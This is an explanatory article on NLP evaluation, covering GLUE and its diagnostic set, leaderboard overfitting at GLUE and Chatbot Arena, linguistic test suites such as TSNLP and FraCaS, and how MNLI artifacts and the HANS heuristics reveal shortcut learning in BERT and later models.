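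GLUE made it much easier to compare methods. GPT and BERT were both showcased on it, and because the tasks were the same, the difference between GPT's 72.8 and BERT's 80.2 meant more than it would have if each model had been tested on its own selection of datasets. The results were also early evidence that pretraining transfers, since models that had first learned from unlabelled text did better across tasks as different as judging grammar, sentiment and entailment. Wang and colleagues think GLUE was well suited to revealing this because its datasets varied in size, subject and format, and because it placed no restrictions on how a system worked.

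This success made the ranking less useful. In 2019 Wang and colleagues concluded that GLUE was no longer a suitable measure of progress towards its own goals, although much remained to be done. Researchers can still use the tasks for more modest purposes, such as comparing two smaller models or two ways of training one, even though the best systems passed the human baseline long ago. *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, the 2025 paper that omits WNLI from its average, uses GLUE in work on training methods. TrGLUE, from the same year, is a Turkish benchmark modelled on GLUE.

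### Repeated submissions and private variants

A private test set prevents competitors from copying the answers, but they still learn something about it from every score they receive. If a team has 50 equally good versions of a system, chance might move each version's GLUE score by about 0.3 points. WNLI's small test set alone would cause that much variation for a system that gets 89% of its items right. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 50 scores would be nearly 0.7 points too high on average. Versions of one system tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller, but the lead in July 2019 was only 0.1 points.

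At GLUE's limit of two submissions a day, this would take 25 days. SuperGLUE's builders added a limit of six a month. Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is in practice. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite Hardt's 2017 work on tuning a model's settings to a private test set through repeated submissions, and a 2020 paper by Miller and colleagues arguing that the concern is overblown.

The same question came up, with much more at stake, at Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard started in 2023 for conversational models. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then estimates each model's strength with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a model of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a / (a + b). It converts the strengths to a scale like chess ratings, where a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the votes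 and one with an 11-point lead wins just under 52%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many versions of a model anonymously on Chatbot Arena and then published the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

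To measure the advantage, they submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. Two versions of a larger model, each slightly better on different tests, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. They also simulated the gain from picking the best of many variants, but they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

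The operators, now called Arena, replied correctly that the two scores of the identical model lie within each other's margins of error. They also objected that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. Their own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which shrinks as new votes come in after release. They added that any company may test variants, and that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

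*Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, usefully distinguishes two reasons why the best of many variants scores higher. One is luck, which new votes correct, and the other is that some variants really are better. The operators say that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. Their case is stronger on luck than on the second reason, which is less reassuring because "better" here means better at winning votes. The operators said in April 2025 that Meta should have made clearer that its ranked Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference, in a statement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2025). They then added the publicly available version separately. Willison also complained that their first response to Singh and colleagues did not address the unpublished scores, which would help outsiders judge how well a company usually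 does.

Companies can also train on the requests and votes they receive, much as GLUE competitors fine-tuned on data like the test data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of requests similar to Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena answered that ArenaHard has only 500 requests and that a language model judges the answers, so the result does not apply directly to human votes. The experiment does show that a model can improve greatly on one kind of request without becoming much better in general.

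Singh and colleagues asked for a limit on private variants, for example three at a time, and for every score to be published permanently. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated April 2026), still allows companies to test several variants and receive the results privately. If a company releases a model after testing it anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This addresses scores that were high by luck, but companies can still choose the variant that voters like best.

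## TSNLP and GLUE's diagnostic set: tests built around named phenomena

An average score over sampled items shows which of two systems is ahead, but not which constructions each gets wrong. Someone writing a computer grammar needs to know which constructions to fix. *HP - NL Test Suite* (Flickinger, Friedman and colleagues, 1987), developed at Hewlett-Packard, lists short English sentences by grammatical phenomenon and marks the incorrect ones with an asterisk. Under preposition selection, "Abrams works for Browne" and "Abrams approves of Browne" are correct, while "Abrams works of Browne" and "Abrams approves for Browne" have asterisks. A parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, should accept the first two and reject the others.

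Nearly all the sentences are about Abrams, Browne, Chiang and Devito, who hire, interview and manage one another in an office. Because the vocabulary is so small, a developer can rule out rare words as the reason for a failure. But a parser with a faulty entry for "hire" will fail on many items that were written to test something else.

Balkan and colleagues thought the Hewlett-Packard test suite was perhaps the best known of its time. Oepen (2008), in *Copy of the Hewlett-Packard test suite?*, reports that researchers converted it to the format of the European project TSNLP in the mid-1990s, and that he was still distributing it as the CSLI test suite.

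### How TSNLP wrote its items

TSNLP (Test Suites for Natural Language Processing) ran from December 1993 to March 1996 with European Commission funding. Its partners were the University of Essex, a research institute at the University of Geneva, the German research centre DFKI and the aerospace company Aerospatiale. Their survey of existing suites found that most served one particular system or merely listed interesting examples, so other developers could not easily reuse them. The partners set out to write general suites in English, French and German. Each has about 5,000 items, compared with some 3,000 in the Hewlett-Packard suite.

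Lehmann and colleagues list ten core phenomena, which the project chose by judging their linguistic relevance and frequency in each language:

- complementation, meaning which objects and other complements a word requires or allows
- agreement, as between a subject and its verb
- modification
- diathesis, such as the contrast between active and passive
- modality, tense and aspect
- sentence and clause types
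- word order
- coordination
- negation
- a remainder that includes parentheses and expressions of time

Each item tests one phenomenon, or one feature of it. To keep other difficulties out, the guidelines called for short declarative sentences without modifiers, and for a small vocabulary from a limited domain. Writers avoided ambiguous words unless they were testing ambiguity.

The database also records what each phenomenon presupposes. The French sentence "L'ingénieur vient" ("The engineer is coming") illustrates verbs that take no object, and its entry lists agreement as a prerequisite. When a system fails on this sentence, a developer can check the agreement items first. If the system passes those, the fault probably lies in how it handles verbs without objects.

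Almost two-thirds of the items are ungrammatical. Without them, a program that accepted every string of words would get a perfect score. The writers derived the incorrect sentences from correct ones by four operations, alone or in combination:

| Operation | Correct | Incorrect | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | L'ingénieur vient. | L'ingénieur viens. | The verb has the form for "I" or "you" |
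| Addition | Der Manager arbeitet. ("The manager works.") | Der Manager arbeitet den Vortrag. ("The manager works the talk.") | The verb takes no object |
| Deletion | Der Manager hält den Vortrag. ("The manager gives the talk.") | Der Manager hält. | The object is missing |
| Permutation | He saw the boy. | He the boy saw. | The object comes before the verb |

Each row is a minimal pair, but the deletion example shows how hard it is to keep ambiguity out. "Halten" can also mean "to stop", so a parser that accepts "Der Manager hält" may be reading it as "The manager stops".

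The labels also depend on the judgement of whoever writes them. Flickinger and colleagues accepted "Me and her interviewed Abrams", which many teachers would correct, but marked "Me and she interviewed Abrams" as ungrammatical.

### A French grammar checker and two other trials

Aerospatiale ran the French suite on a commercial grammar checker. The checker handled agreement well in both clauses and noun phrases, whether the items were correct or incorrect. It did not handle complementation reliably, especially with adjectives (an English equivalent is "capable of winning" versus "capable to win"). It missed many of the incorrect items, handled full sentences better than fragments, and could not fully analyse 19% of the material.

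The checker's developers could see from these results that they needed to work on complements. A buyer whose staff mostly made agreement errors might have been content with the product as it was. A single accuracy figure would have been much less useful to both.

The Essex group tested SECC, a program that checks whether technical writers keep to a simplified form of English. Many of SECC's rules concern particular words, but the suite focuses on syntax, so the testers had to write many new items. Even a general suite evidently needs adapting to the system under test, and the project's design allowed for this. DFKI connected the German suite to its own parser and could run the items overnight after each change to the grammar to see what had improved and what had broken. None of the three trials had systems compete against each other.

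An overall percentage would in any case have been hard to interpret. Of the 4,618 English items, 1,196 concern agreement within noun phrases and only 196 concern tense, aspect and modality. Noun phrases have more items because there are many ways to vary them systematically, not because they are six times as important. A checker that failed on noun-phrase agreement alone would lose 26 percentage points. Users could add their own ratings of frequency or relevance to the database, but Lehmann and colleagues left it to future work to link the items to corpora and measure how common each phenomenon was.

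### FraCaS: inference in place of grammaticality

A system can recognise that "He the boy saw" is bad English without understanding the correct version. FraCaS, another European project of the 1990s, produced a test suite for meaning. Cooper, Crouch and colleagues (1996) published it in *Using the Framework* as a collection of inference problems. Each problem has one or more premises and a question, usually answered "yes", "no" or "don't know". In *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, MacCartney converted the collection to a machine-readable format and turned the questions into statements, which makes the problems much like the NLI items in GLUE. He counts 346 problems on nine topics, ranging from 80 on quantifiers such as "every" and "no" to 8 on verbs.

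One problem has the premise "No delegate finished the report on time" and the hypothesis "No delegate finished the report". The answer is "don't know", because a delegate may have finished late. In the next problem, the premise is "Some delegates finished the survey on time" and the hypothesis is "Some delegates finished the survey", which follows. Both hypotheses drop "on time", so a system that always treats a shortened sentence as following from the full one will get the survey problem right and the report problem wrong.

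"Some" and "no" differ in what linguists call monotonicity. "Some" creates an upward monotone context, in which a true statement stays true when a more general description replaces a specific one. "No" creates a downward monotone context, in which only the reverse replacement is guaranteed to keep the statement true. For example, if no delegate finished the report, then no delegate finished it on time.

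Cooper and colleagues did not write the FraCaS problems for automatic scoring. MacCartney found 41 with answers outside the standard three. For example, given that few great tenors are poor, the answer to whether there are great tenors who are poor is "Not many". Wang and colleagues describe FraCaS in the GLUE paper as a minimal and uniform set of examples for testing linguistic theories.

### GLUE's 1,100 diagnostic examples

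Wang and colleagues based their diagnostic set roughly on the phenomena in FraCaS, but started from real sentences. They chose a phenomenon, found a sentence in the news, on Reddit, in Wikipedia or in an academic paper that could easily illustrate it, and edited that sentence in two ways to make a pair. They kept the edits small so the two sentences shared most of their words and structure. Where possible, they made several pairs with different labels from the same source sentence.

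They then labelled every pair twice, taking each sentence in turn as the premise. One of their pairs is:

- I have never seen a hummingbird not flying.
- I have never seen a hummingbird.

When the first sentence is the premise, the label is "neutral", because the speaker may have seen hummingbirds only in flight or may never have seen one at all. When the second is the premise, the label is "entailment", because a person who has never seen a hummingbird has never seen one sitting still. The shared words are the same in both directions, so a system that uses only this overlap will give the same answer twice and get at least one wrong.

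The result is about 1,100 labelled examples, of which 42% are entailments, 35% neutral and 23% contradictions. Their tags cover 33 phenomena in four categories, and an example can belong to more than one:

| Category | Examples | Some of its phenomena |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical semantics | 368 | Words that imply other words, names, "agree" and "disagree" |
| Predicate-argument structure | 424 | Active and passive, what a pronoun refers to, relative clauses |
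| Logic | 364 | Negation, "or", "if", monotonicity |
| Knowledge | 284 | Common sense, facts about the world |

Crowdsourced inference data often contain annotation artifacts, so Wang and colleagues checked whether classifiers could exploit the same artifacts on their diagnostic set. They trained two simple classifiers to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, one on SNLI and one on MNLI. On the diagnostic examples, the SNLI classifier was right 32.7% of the time and the MNLI classifier 36.4%. Random guessing among the three labels would be right about 33% of the time, and always answering "entailment" would be right 42% of the time.

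The check does not rule out patterns found only in the diagnostic set, because neither classifier trained on it. But GLUE provides no training data for that set, so a competitor's system could not normally learn such patterns either.

### Results for the first baselines

Wang and colleagues scored the set with R3, a version of the Matthews correlation for three labels. Six language processing researchers labelled a sample of 100 examples and averaged 0.80. The best baseline scored 0.28.

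A different baseline had the highest GLUE score. Wang and colleagues trained six models in two ways, with a separate copy for each task and jointly on all nine tasks. In the table, CoVe refers to word representations taken from a translation system.

| Model | GLUE, separate | GLUE, joint | Diagnostic, separate | Diagnostic, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 63.9 | 64.2 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| With ELMo | 66.4 | 67.7 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
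| With CoVe | 64.0 | 62.9 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| With attention | 63.9 | 65.6 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| With attention and ELMo | 66.5 | 70.0 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| With attention and CoVe | 63.2 | 63.1 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

Joint training raised the GLUE score of four models but lowered the diagnostic score of five. Wang and colleagues suspect that the other tasks interfered with MNLI, whose classifier each model also used for the diagnostic examples. The results for the model with attention and ELMo fit this explanation. Its MNLI accuracy fell from about 77% to 74%, while its score on STS-B, the task of rating how similar two sentences are, rose by 19 points. STS-B accounts for more than half of the model's 3.5-point gain on GLUE. The GLUE and diagnostic scores therefore diverged partly because GLUE also measures skills other than inference, which is no fault in itself. But a developer who looked only at the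 GLUE average would have chosen the version that was worse at inference.

The same model's results on particular phenomena vary widely:

| Phenomenon | Example | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal quantifiers | "All parakeets have two wings" entails "My parakeet has two wings" | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Double negation | "The form is not unreadable" entails "The form is readable" | 0.42 | 0.05 |
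| Downward monotone contexts | "The time has not been set" does not entail "The time has not been considered" | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Restrictivity | "She answered all the letters that came today" does not entail "She answered all the letters" | −0.26 | −0.26 |

A score clearly below zero means that a model does worse than guessing, usually because it follows a wrong rule. Wang and colleagues found such a rule in the answers of the models with attention, which treated deleting a word, or replacing it with a more general one, as a sign of entailment. The rule gives the right answer in the example of the delegates who finished the survey, but the wrong one in the example of those who did not finish the report.

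A high score is harder to interpret than a low one. Most of the models did well on universal quantifiers, but Wang and colleagues found that noticing a word such as "all" was often sufficient to get the answer right. Editing pairs by hand evidently had not removed every shortcut, so the 0.85 is weaker evidence that a model understands a phenomenon than the −0.26 is that it doesn't.

### From 2019 to current models

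Wang and colleagues report in the SuperGLUE paper that the best diagnostic score had risen to 0.42 by mid-2019. Systems had improved on double negation but still did poorly on restrictivity, and particularly badly on disjunction (sentences with "or") and downward monotone contexts. XLNet had just passed the human baseline on the nine scored tasks, but on the diagnostic set systems had closed only about a quarter of the gap between the best original baseline and the human score.

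The GLUE human score comes from crowdworkers and the diagnostic one from researchers, so the two are not quite comparable, but expertise probably explains little of the gap. For SuperGLUE, crowdworkers who had practised on RTE labelled a sample of the diagnostic examples, and their majority answers were 88% accurate, with a Matthews correlation of 0.77.

This later version of the test has only two labels, "entailment" and "not entailment", because SuperGLUE does not include MNLI. Competitors use their RTE model instead. BERT scored 0.23 when fine-tuned on RTE alone by its developers' standard method, and 0.38 when trained on MNLI first. The pretrained model and the phenomena tested were the same both times, so a diagnostic score also depends on how much inference data a system was trained on. A low score does not prove that pretraining failed to teach the model about negation, for example.

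In slides from 2020, Bowman put the gap between people and Google's T5 at ten points. He used two sentences of the same form to illustrate what remained difficult. "I ate pizza with olives" entails "I ate olives", but "I ate pizza with some friends" does not entail "I ate some friends".

The leading models of 2025 and 2026 seem to have no published diagnostic scores. CodeSOTA, a website that collects benchmark results, dates the last meaningful SuperGLUE submissions to late 2022 and notes that the developers of the leading models report other benchmarks instead. Models have improved so much since T5 that T5's ten-point gap is a poor guide to what they can do now.

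Researchers still write new tests of the same phenomena. *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025) tests double negation by looking at what a later sentence can refer back to. "It is barking" makes sense after "There is a dog in the garden" but not after "There is no dog in the garden". It makes sense again after "It is not true that there is no dog in the garden". The experimenters compared the probabilities that models gave to such continuations. All the models gave them a higher probability after the plain positive context than after the negated one. Three had trouble giving them a higher probability after double negation than after single negation, and two Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters gave them a higher probability after single negation.

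Adding the words "in fact" improved most models' results on double negation, but it also made all of them wrongly score the negated context higher than the plain positive one. The experimenters suggest that "in fact" tends to occur with double negation in ordinary text and so makes the continuation more probable. If so, even a closely controlled comparison can measure familiarity with a phrase as well as the intended skill.

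### Why it stayed out of the score

Wang and colleagues provided the diagnostic set "not as a benchmark, but as an analysis tool". They meant it for studying errors, comparing models on each phenomenon and writing harder examples. Every GLUE submission still had to include answers to it.

Their main reason is that the builders picked the examples by hand, and inference has no natural distribution of inputs to sample from. Film reviews exist outside of tests, so one can estimate how often a system would mislabel them, but people don't ordinarily collect premises and hypotheses. An overall score of 0.42 therefore does not predict how well a system will do in any application. Counting the set as a tenth task would also have raised inference's share of the GLUE score from 44% to 50%.

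For the same reason, the GLUE paper advises against comparing one model's scores on different phenomena. The model that scored 0.85 on universal quantifiers and 0.42 on double negation may simply have met easier examples of quantifiers. Two models' scores on double negation can be compared because both models answered the same examples.

Wang and colleagues admit that the choice of phenomena is also open to dispute. In *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena*, AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) found no standard list of phenomena and no agreed names for them. CLUE, a Chinese counterpart of GLUE, has nine broad categories without subdivisions, including one for comparatives, which GLUE does not list separately. The Arabic benchmark ALUE has 1,147 examples and makes quantification a separate category, while GLUE puts it under logic. Two systems with the same "logic" score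 on different suites may therefore have been tested on quite different phenomena. AL Jallad and colleagues propose a shared hierarchy that linguists would supervise.

Balkan and colleagues' concern about sentences that no one utters applies to the Hewlett-Packard suite, which lists "Browne could have been being interviewed by Abrams" as correct. A parser could reject that sentence for years without anyone noticing. GLUE's builders started from real sentences, which makes their examples more natural, but they still chose how many to write for each phenomenon.

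These tests also have few examples of each phenomenon. AL Jallad and colleagues consider FraCaS too small to extrapolate from, and it has only eight problems about verbs, so a single answer changes the score on them by 12.5 points. GLUE's 1,100 diagnostic examples average about 33 per phenomenon, or somewhat more because many have several tags. If a system gets 65% of 33 examples right, the standard error is about eight points, so a ten-point difference between two systems on one phenomenon could easily be chance. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the examples come in reversed pairs made from the same two sentences.

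The original results suggest this too. Of the 17 models that Wang and colleagues tested, eight had exactly the same score on restrictivity, −0.15, although they ranged from a plain average of word representations to networks trained on all of GLUE. The eight may all have made the same mistakes, but identical scores are much more likely when there are only a few examples.

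## MNLI and HANS: high inference scores from word overlap

Competitors answered GLUE's diagnostic examples with the classifiers they had trained on MNLI, GLUE's largest inference dataset, so some of the failures there may come from what the classifiers learned from MNLI. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took the premises from ten kinds of existing text and hired crowdworkers to write the hypotheses. For each premise, a worker wrote three sentences about the situation it described: one that was definitely correct (entailment), one that might be correct (neutral) and one that was definitely incorrect (contradiction).

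Four other workers then labelled each development and test pair. The majority label matched the writer's own in 92.6% of cases, so the labels are mostly sound. The weakness, as Linzen described, is that a worker who needs a false sentence quickly can insert a negation. For the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way", a worker wrote "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later". Williams and colleagues themselves found that 48% of the pairs that contain a negation are contradictions, compared with about a third of all pairs.

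The same procedure produced an older dataset, SNLI, with photo captions as premises. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, illustrate the workers' habits with a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis drops most of the details and mentions only that at least three people are there. The neutral one adds a purpose, supporting her family, and the contradiction uses "not" to deny that she takes any money.

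The instructions may have encouraged some of this, because their example changed two dogs in a field to "animals outdoors" in one sentence and to puppies trying to catch a stick in another. Other clues are specific to the photos. "Sleeping" contradicts nearly any activity, and "cat" suggests a contradiction, probably because so many pictures showed dogs.

### Predicting the label without the premise

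If a dataset tests inference, a classifier given only the hypothesis, without the premise, should do no better than one that always gives the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues tested this with a simple program that uses only the words and word pairs in the hypothesis. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same test with a neural network in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. The table compares their accuracy, in per cent, with the best published result at the time for a model given both sentences.

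| Dataset | Most common label | Hypothesis only, Gururangan and colleagues | Hypothesis only, Poliak and colleagues | Both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 89.3 |
| MNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 | 80.6 |
| MNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 | 83.2 |

On MNLI examples from genres that also appear in the training data, the network without premises closed about 44% of the accuracy gap between always guessing the most common label and the best published model. It closed 63% of the corresponding gap on SNLI.

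Poliak and colleagues looked for "give-away" words by calculating, for each word, the share of hypotheses containing it that have a particular label. In their SNLI list, "Nobody" occurs 52 times, always in a contradiction, and "sleeping" occurs 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. No single word accounts for much of the total. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting such pairs doesn't solve the problem. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word only in entailments and neutral pairs, making it a clue to those labels.

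A model can sometimes score well without the premise by using knowledge of the world rather than an artifact of the dataset. Poliak and colleagues tested this hypothesis-only approach on ten datasets, and on six it beat always guessing the most common label. On one of the six, their network reached 86.6%, above the best published score of 80.6% for a model given both sentences. Many hypotheses in that dataset resemble "Experts were sentient", which a model can judge from knowing what experts are. That is a kind of understanding, though not inference from a premise. The give-away words in SNLI are harder to defend this way, since knowledge of the world doesn't explain why a hypothesis about sleeping people should be labeled a contradiction.

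Models that read both sentences could ignore the clues. To check whether they did, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of the three full models they tested scored 77.0% on MNLI's familiar kinds of text, with 87.6% on the easy pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones. Some of this gap comes from how the pairs were selected, because the clues in a hard pair usually point to a wrong label. But 64.1% is still far above the one third expected from random guessing, so the model was also using the premise. Its overall score evidently reflected both inference and guesswork from the hypothesis, but how much of each cannot be determined from the score.

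Dataset builders still check how well models score when they read only the hypothesis. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports F1 scores of 77 to 88 for two models that read both sentences, and 21 to 29 when the same models read only the hypothesis.

### Three heuristics and 30,000 test pairs

Hiding the premise cannot reveal a shortcut that compares the two sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were learning three such shortcuts from MNLI, and built a test suite called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to find out. Each shortcut is a rule for answering "entailment":

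| Heuristic | Answers "entailment" if | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise | "The lawyer was advised by the actor", so "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer", so "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer", so "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced", so "The lawyer danced" |
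| Constituent | the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted", so "The judges shouted" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist", so "The actor slept" |

"The lawyer danced" is a subsequence of "The senator near the lawyer danced" but not a constituent, or grammatical unit, because "the lawyer" belongs with "near". Every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence consists of words from the premise, so McCoy and colleagues made sure that the items testing a broader rule did not also fit a narrower one.

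MNLI's training data gave good reason to expect these rules. In 2,419 of its training pairs, every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, and 2,158 of those pairs are entailments, so the overlap rule is right for 89% of them. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those 133 by learning a separate rule about negation, without using word order.

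The exceptions make up only 0.07% of the training data. If they are equally rare in the test data, a model that gets every one of them wrong loses less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, so the MNLI score barely reflects this failure. The strict overlap rule also cannot explain much of a high MNLI score, since it applies to just 0.6% of the pairs. A looser tendency to treat shared words as a sign of entailment could contribute more.

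McCoy and colleagues generated the HANS items from templates, using a program to fill the gaps from a word list. One template has the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" and the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". For each of the three heuristics, they wrote five templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it fails. Each template produced 1,000 items, for a total of 30,000. Nearly any noun on the list can sensibly be the subject or object of nearly any verb, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis just because it is absurd, as it could with "The book read the student". The researchers also chose verbs that appear in the required constructions at least 50 times in MNLI's training data.

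HANS has only two labels, because the line between "neutral" and "contradiction" was often unclear for these sentences. Either answer counts as "not entailment", and guessing scores 50%. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, the smaller of BERT's two standard versions, on MNLI alone. It scored 84% on MNLI's test data, with these accuracies on HANS:

| Heuristic | Items where the rule is right | Items where the rule fails |
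|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

BERT was following a rule quite consistently, even though the average of the six figures, 55%, looks like guessing. It got every subject-object swap wrong, including the one about the doctors and the lawyer. Three older types of model, which lacked BERT's pretraining, scored 11% or less wherever a rule gave the wrong answer.

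Some HANS items are hard for people too. The templates produce sentences that hardly anyone would write, such as "The judge by the actor stopped the banker", and unnatural sentences are an old objection to test suites. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, compared with the 92% that Nangia and Bowman had found on MNLI, while three people with training in linguistics averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers were about equally accurate when the answer was "entailment" (75%) and when it was not (77%), so these heuristics probably did not cause their mistakes.

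### One hundred runs of the same model

A single fine-tuned BERT might have given an unrepresentative result. In a follow-up, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained model. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the small classifier on top. On the development data, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. All 100 runs were right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and wrong on the same 526.

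On the HANS items where the heuristics fail, the runs were much less alike:

| Heuristic | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |

On subject-object swaps, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across runs. With 1,000 items, the standard error from the choice of items would be less than two points, so the runs had learned different things. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work by Juneja and colleagues that supports this. They found that runs that did well on the overlap items and runs that did badly had settled in separate regions of low training error, as if they had found two different solutions.

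The original result was therefore somewhat worse than typical on the overlap cases, though the average run was still far below chance. More seriously, a leaderboard would put all 100 runs in nearly the same place, even though one might answer most questions about who visited whom correctly and another none. Their MNLI scores span only 1.2 points, which would change a GLUE average by 0.13. It would also be a mistake to conclude that a design generalises well because one run of it did well on HANS.

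Submitting the run with the best validation score does not help much. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-base on MRPC, GLUE's news paraphrase task. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores were on average only 0.09 points better than the rest on the test data. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points, but it would fall to an estimated 0.21 with an unlimited test set, so most of the apparent differences between runs depended on which items happened to be in the test set. BERT-large runs varied more in quality, by an estimated 2.08 points, and validation scores were a better guide.

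### Missing examples or missing ability

McCoy and colleagues thought BERT had originally failed largely because of its training data. Other research had found that BERT can match verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects, so it probably had the grammatical information it needed. To test whether better data would help, they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI's training set, an increase of about 8%. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on all six groups of HANS items, and its MNLI score went from 84.1% to 84.4%.

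The added pairs came from the same templates as the test items, so BERT could have memorised the templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated the training with some templates left out. On the templates left out, BERT was right 84% of the time when the hypothesis came from a relative clause, as in "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" and "The banker called the tourists", but 0% of the time on passives. They also tried a separate set of word-order problems about comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. The extra training raised accuracy on short non-entailments from 28% to 73%, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

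Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, used far fewer examples and avoided the HANS templates. They swapped the subject and object of MNLI hypotheses and used each original sentence as the premise for its swapped version. For example, they paired "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labelled the pair "neutral". If BERT had already learned the grammar but had not connected it with inference, a few such pairs should improve its answers on other constructions too. If it had not learned the grammar, it would have to learn each construction separately.

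Adding 1,215 training pairs raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on items where the overlap rule fails. Accuracy reached 100% on subject-object swaps. It also rose from 41% to 89% on sentences like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", which were not among the additions. This strongly suggests that BERT already had the knowledge needed for those constructions but had not connected it to the inference task. Accuracy on passives reached only 13%, so BERT may have lacked the knowledge needed for them. After the additions, BERT became less accurate on items where the overlap rule gives the right answer.

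This is a good defence of BERT but a weaker defence of MNLI as a benchmark. Accuracy on MNLI was about 84% both before and after the repair, so someone who saw only that figure could not have told the two versions apart.

### Larger and newer models

Stronger pretrained models scored higher on HANS without any special training data. In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) fine-tuned models of several sizes on MNLI, including ALBERT, a variant of BERT that reuses the same parameters in every layer.

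| Model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | 83.1% | 66.6% |
| BERT-base | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| BERT-large | 85.9% | 72.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.5% | 73.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.3% | 80.0% |

Models with higher MNLI scores also had higher HANS scores, except for ALBERT, which scored slightly below BERT-base on MNLI but nearly 13 points above it on HANS. The overall pattern gives the leaderboard some support, since the systems that ranked higher mostly also depended less on these shortcuts.

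Training details mattered almost as much as size. BERT-base, trained with Bhargava and colleagues' own program, averaged 69% on HANS after four passes through the data and scored 84% on MNLI. They found that longer fine-tuning helped. Tu and colleagues, whom they cite, trace this benefit to the few HANS-like pairs in MNLI. A model takes longer to learn from these pairs, and without them the extra training does not help. Size and data are therefore not entirely separate explanations, because a better model may learn more from those few pairs.

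*UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT-base with ordinary fine-tuning still scores only 9.5% on the HANS word-overlap items where the correct answer is not entailment, compared with 84.6% on MNLI. A method that searches for shortcuts and trains the model to avoid them raised the HANS score to 54.3%, with wide variation between runs, and lowered the MNLI score by about a point.

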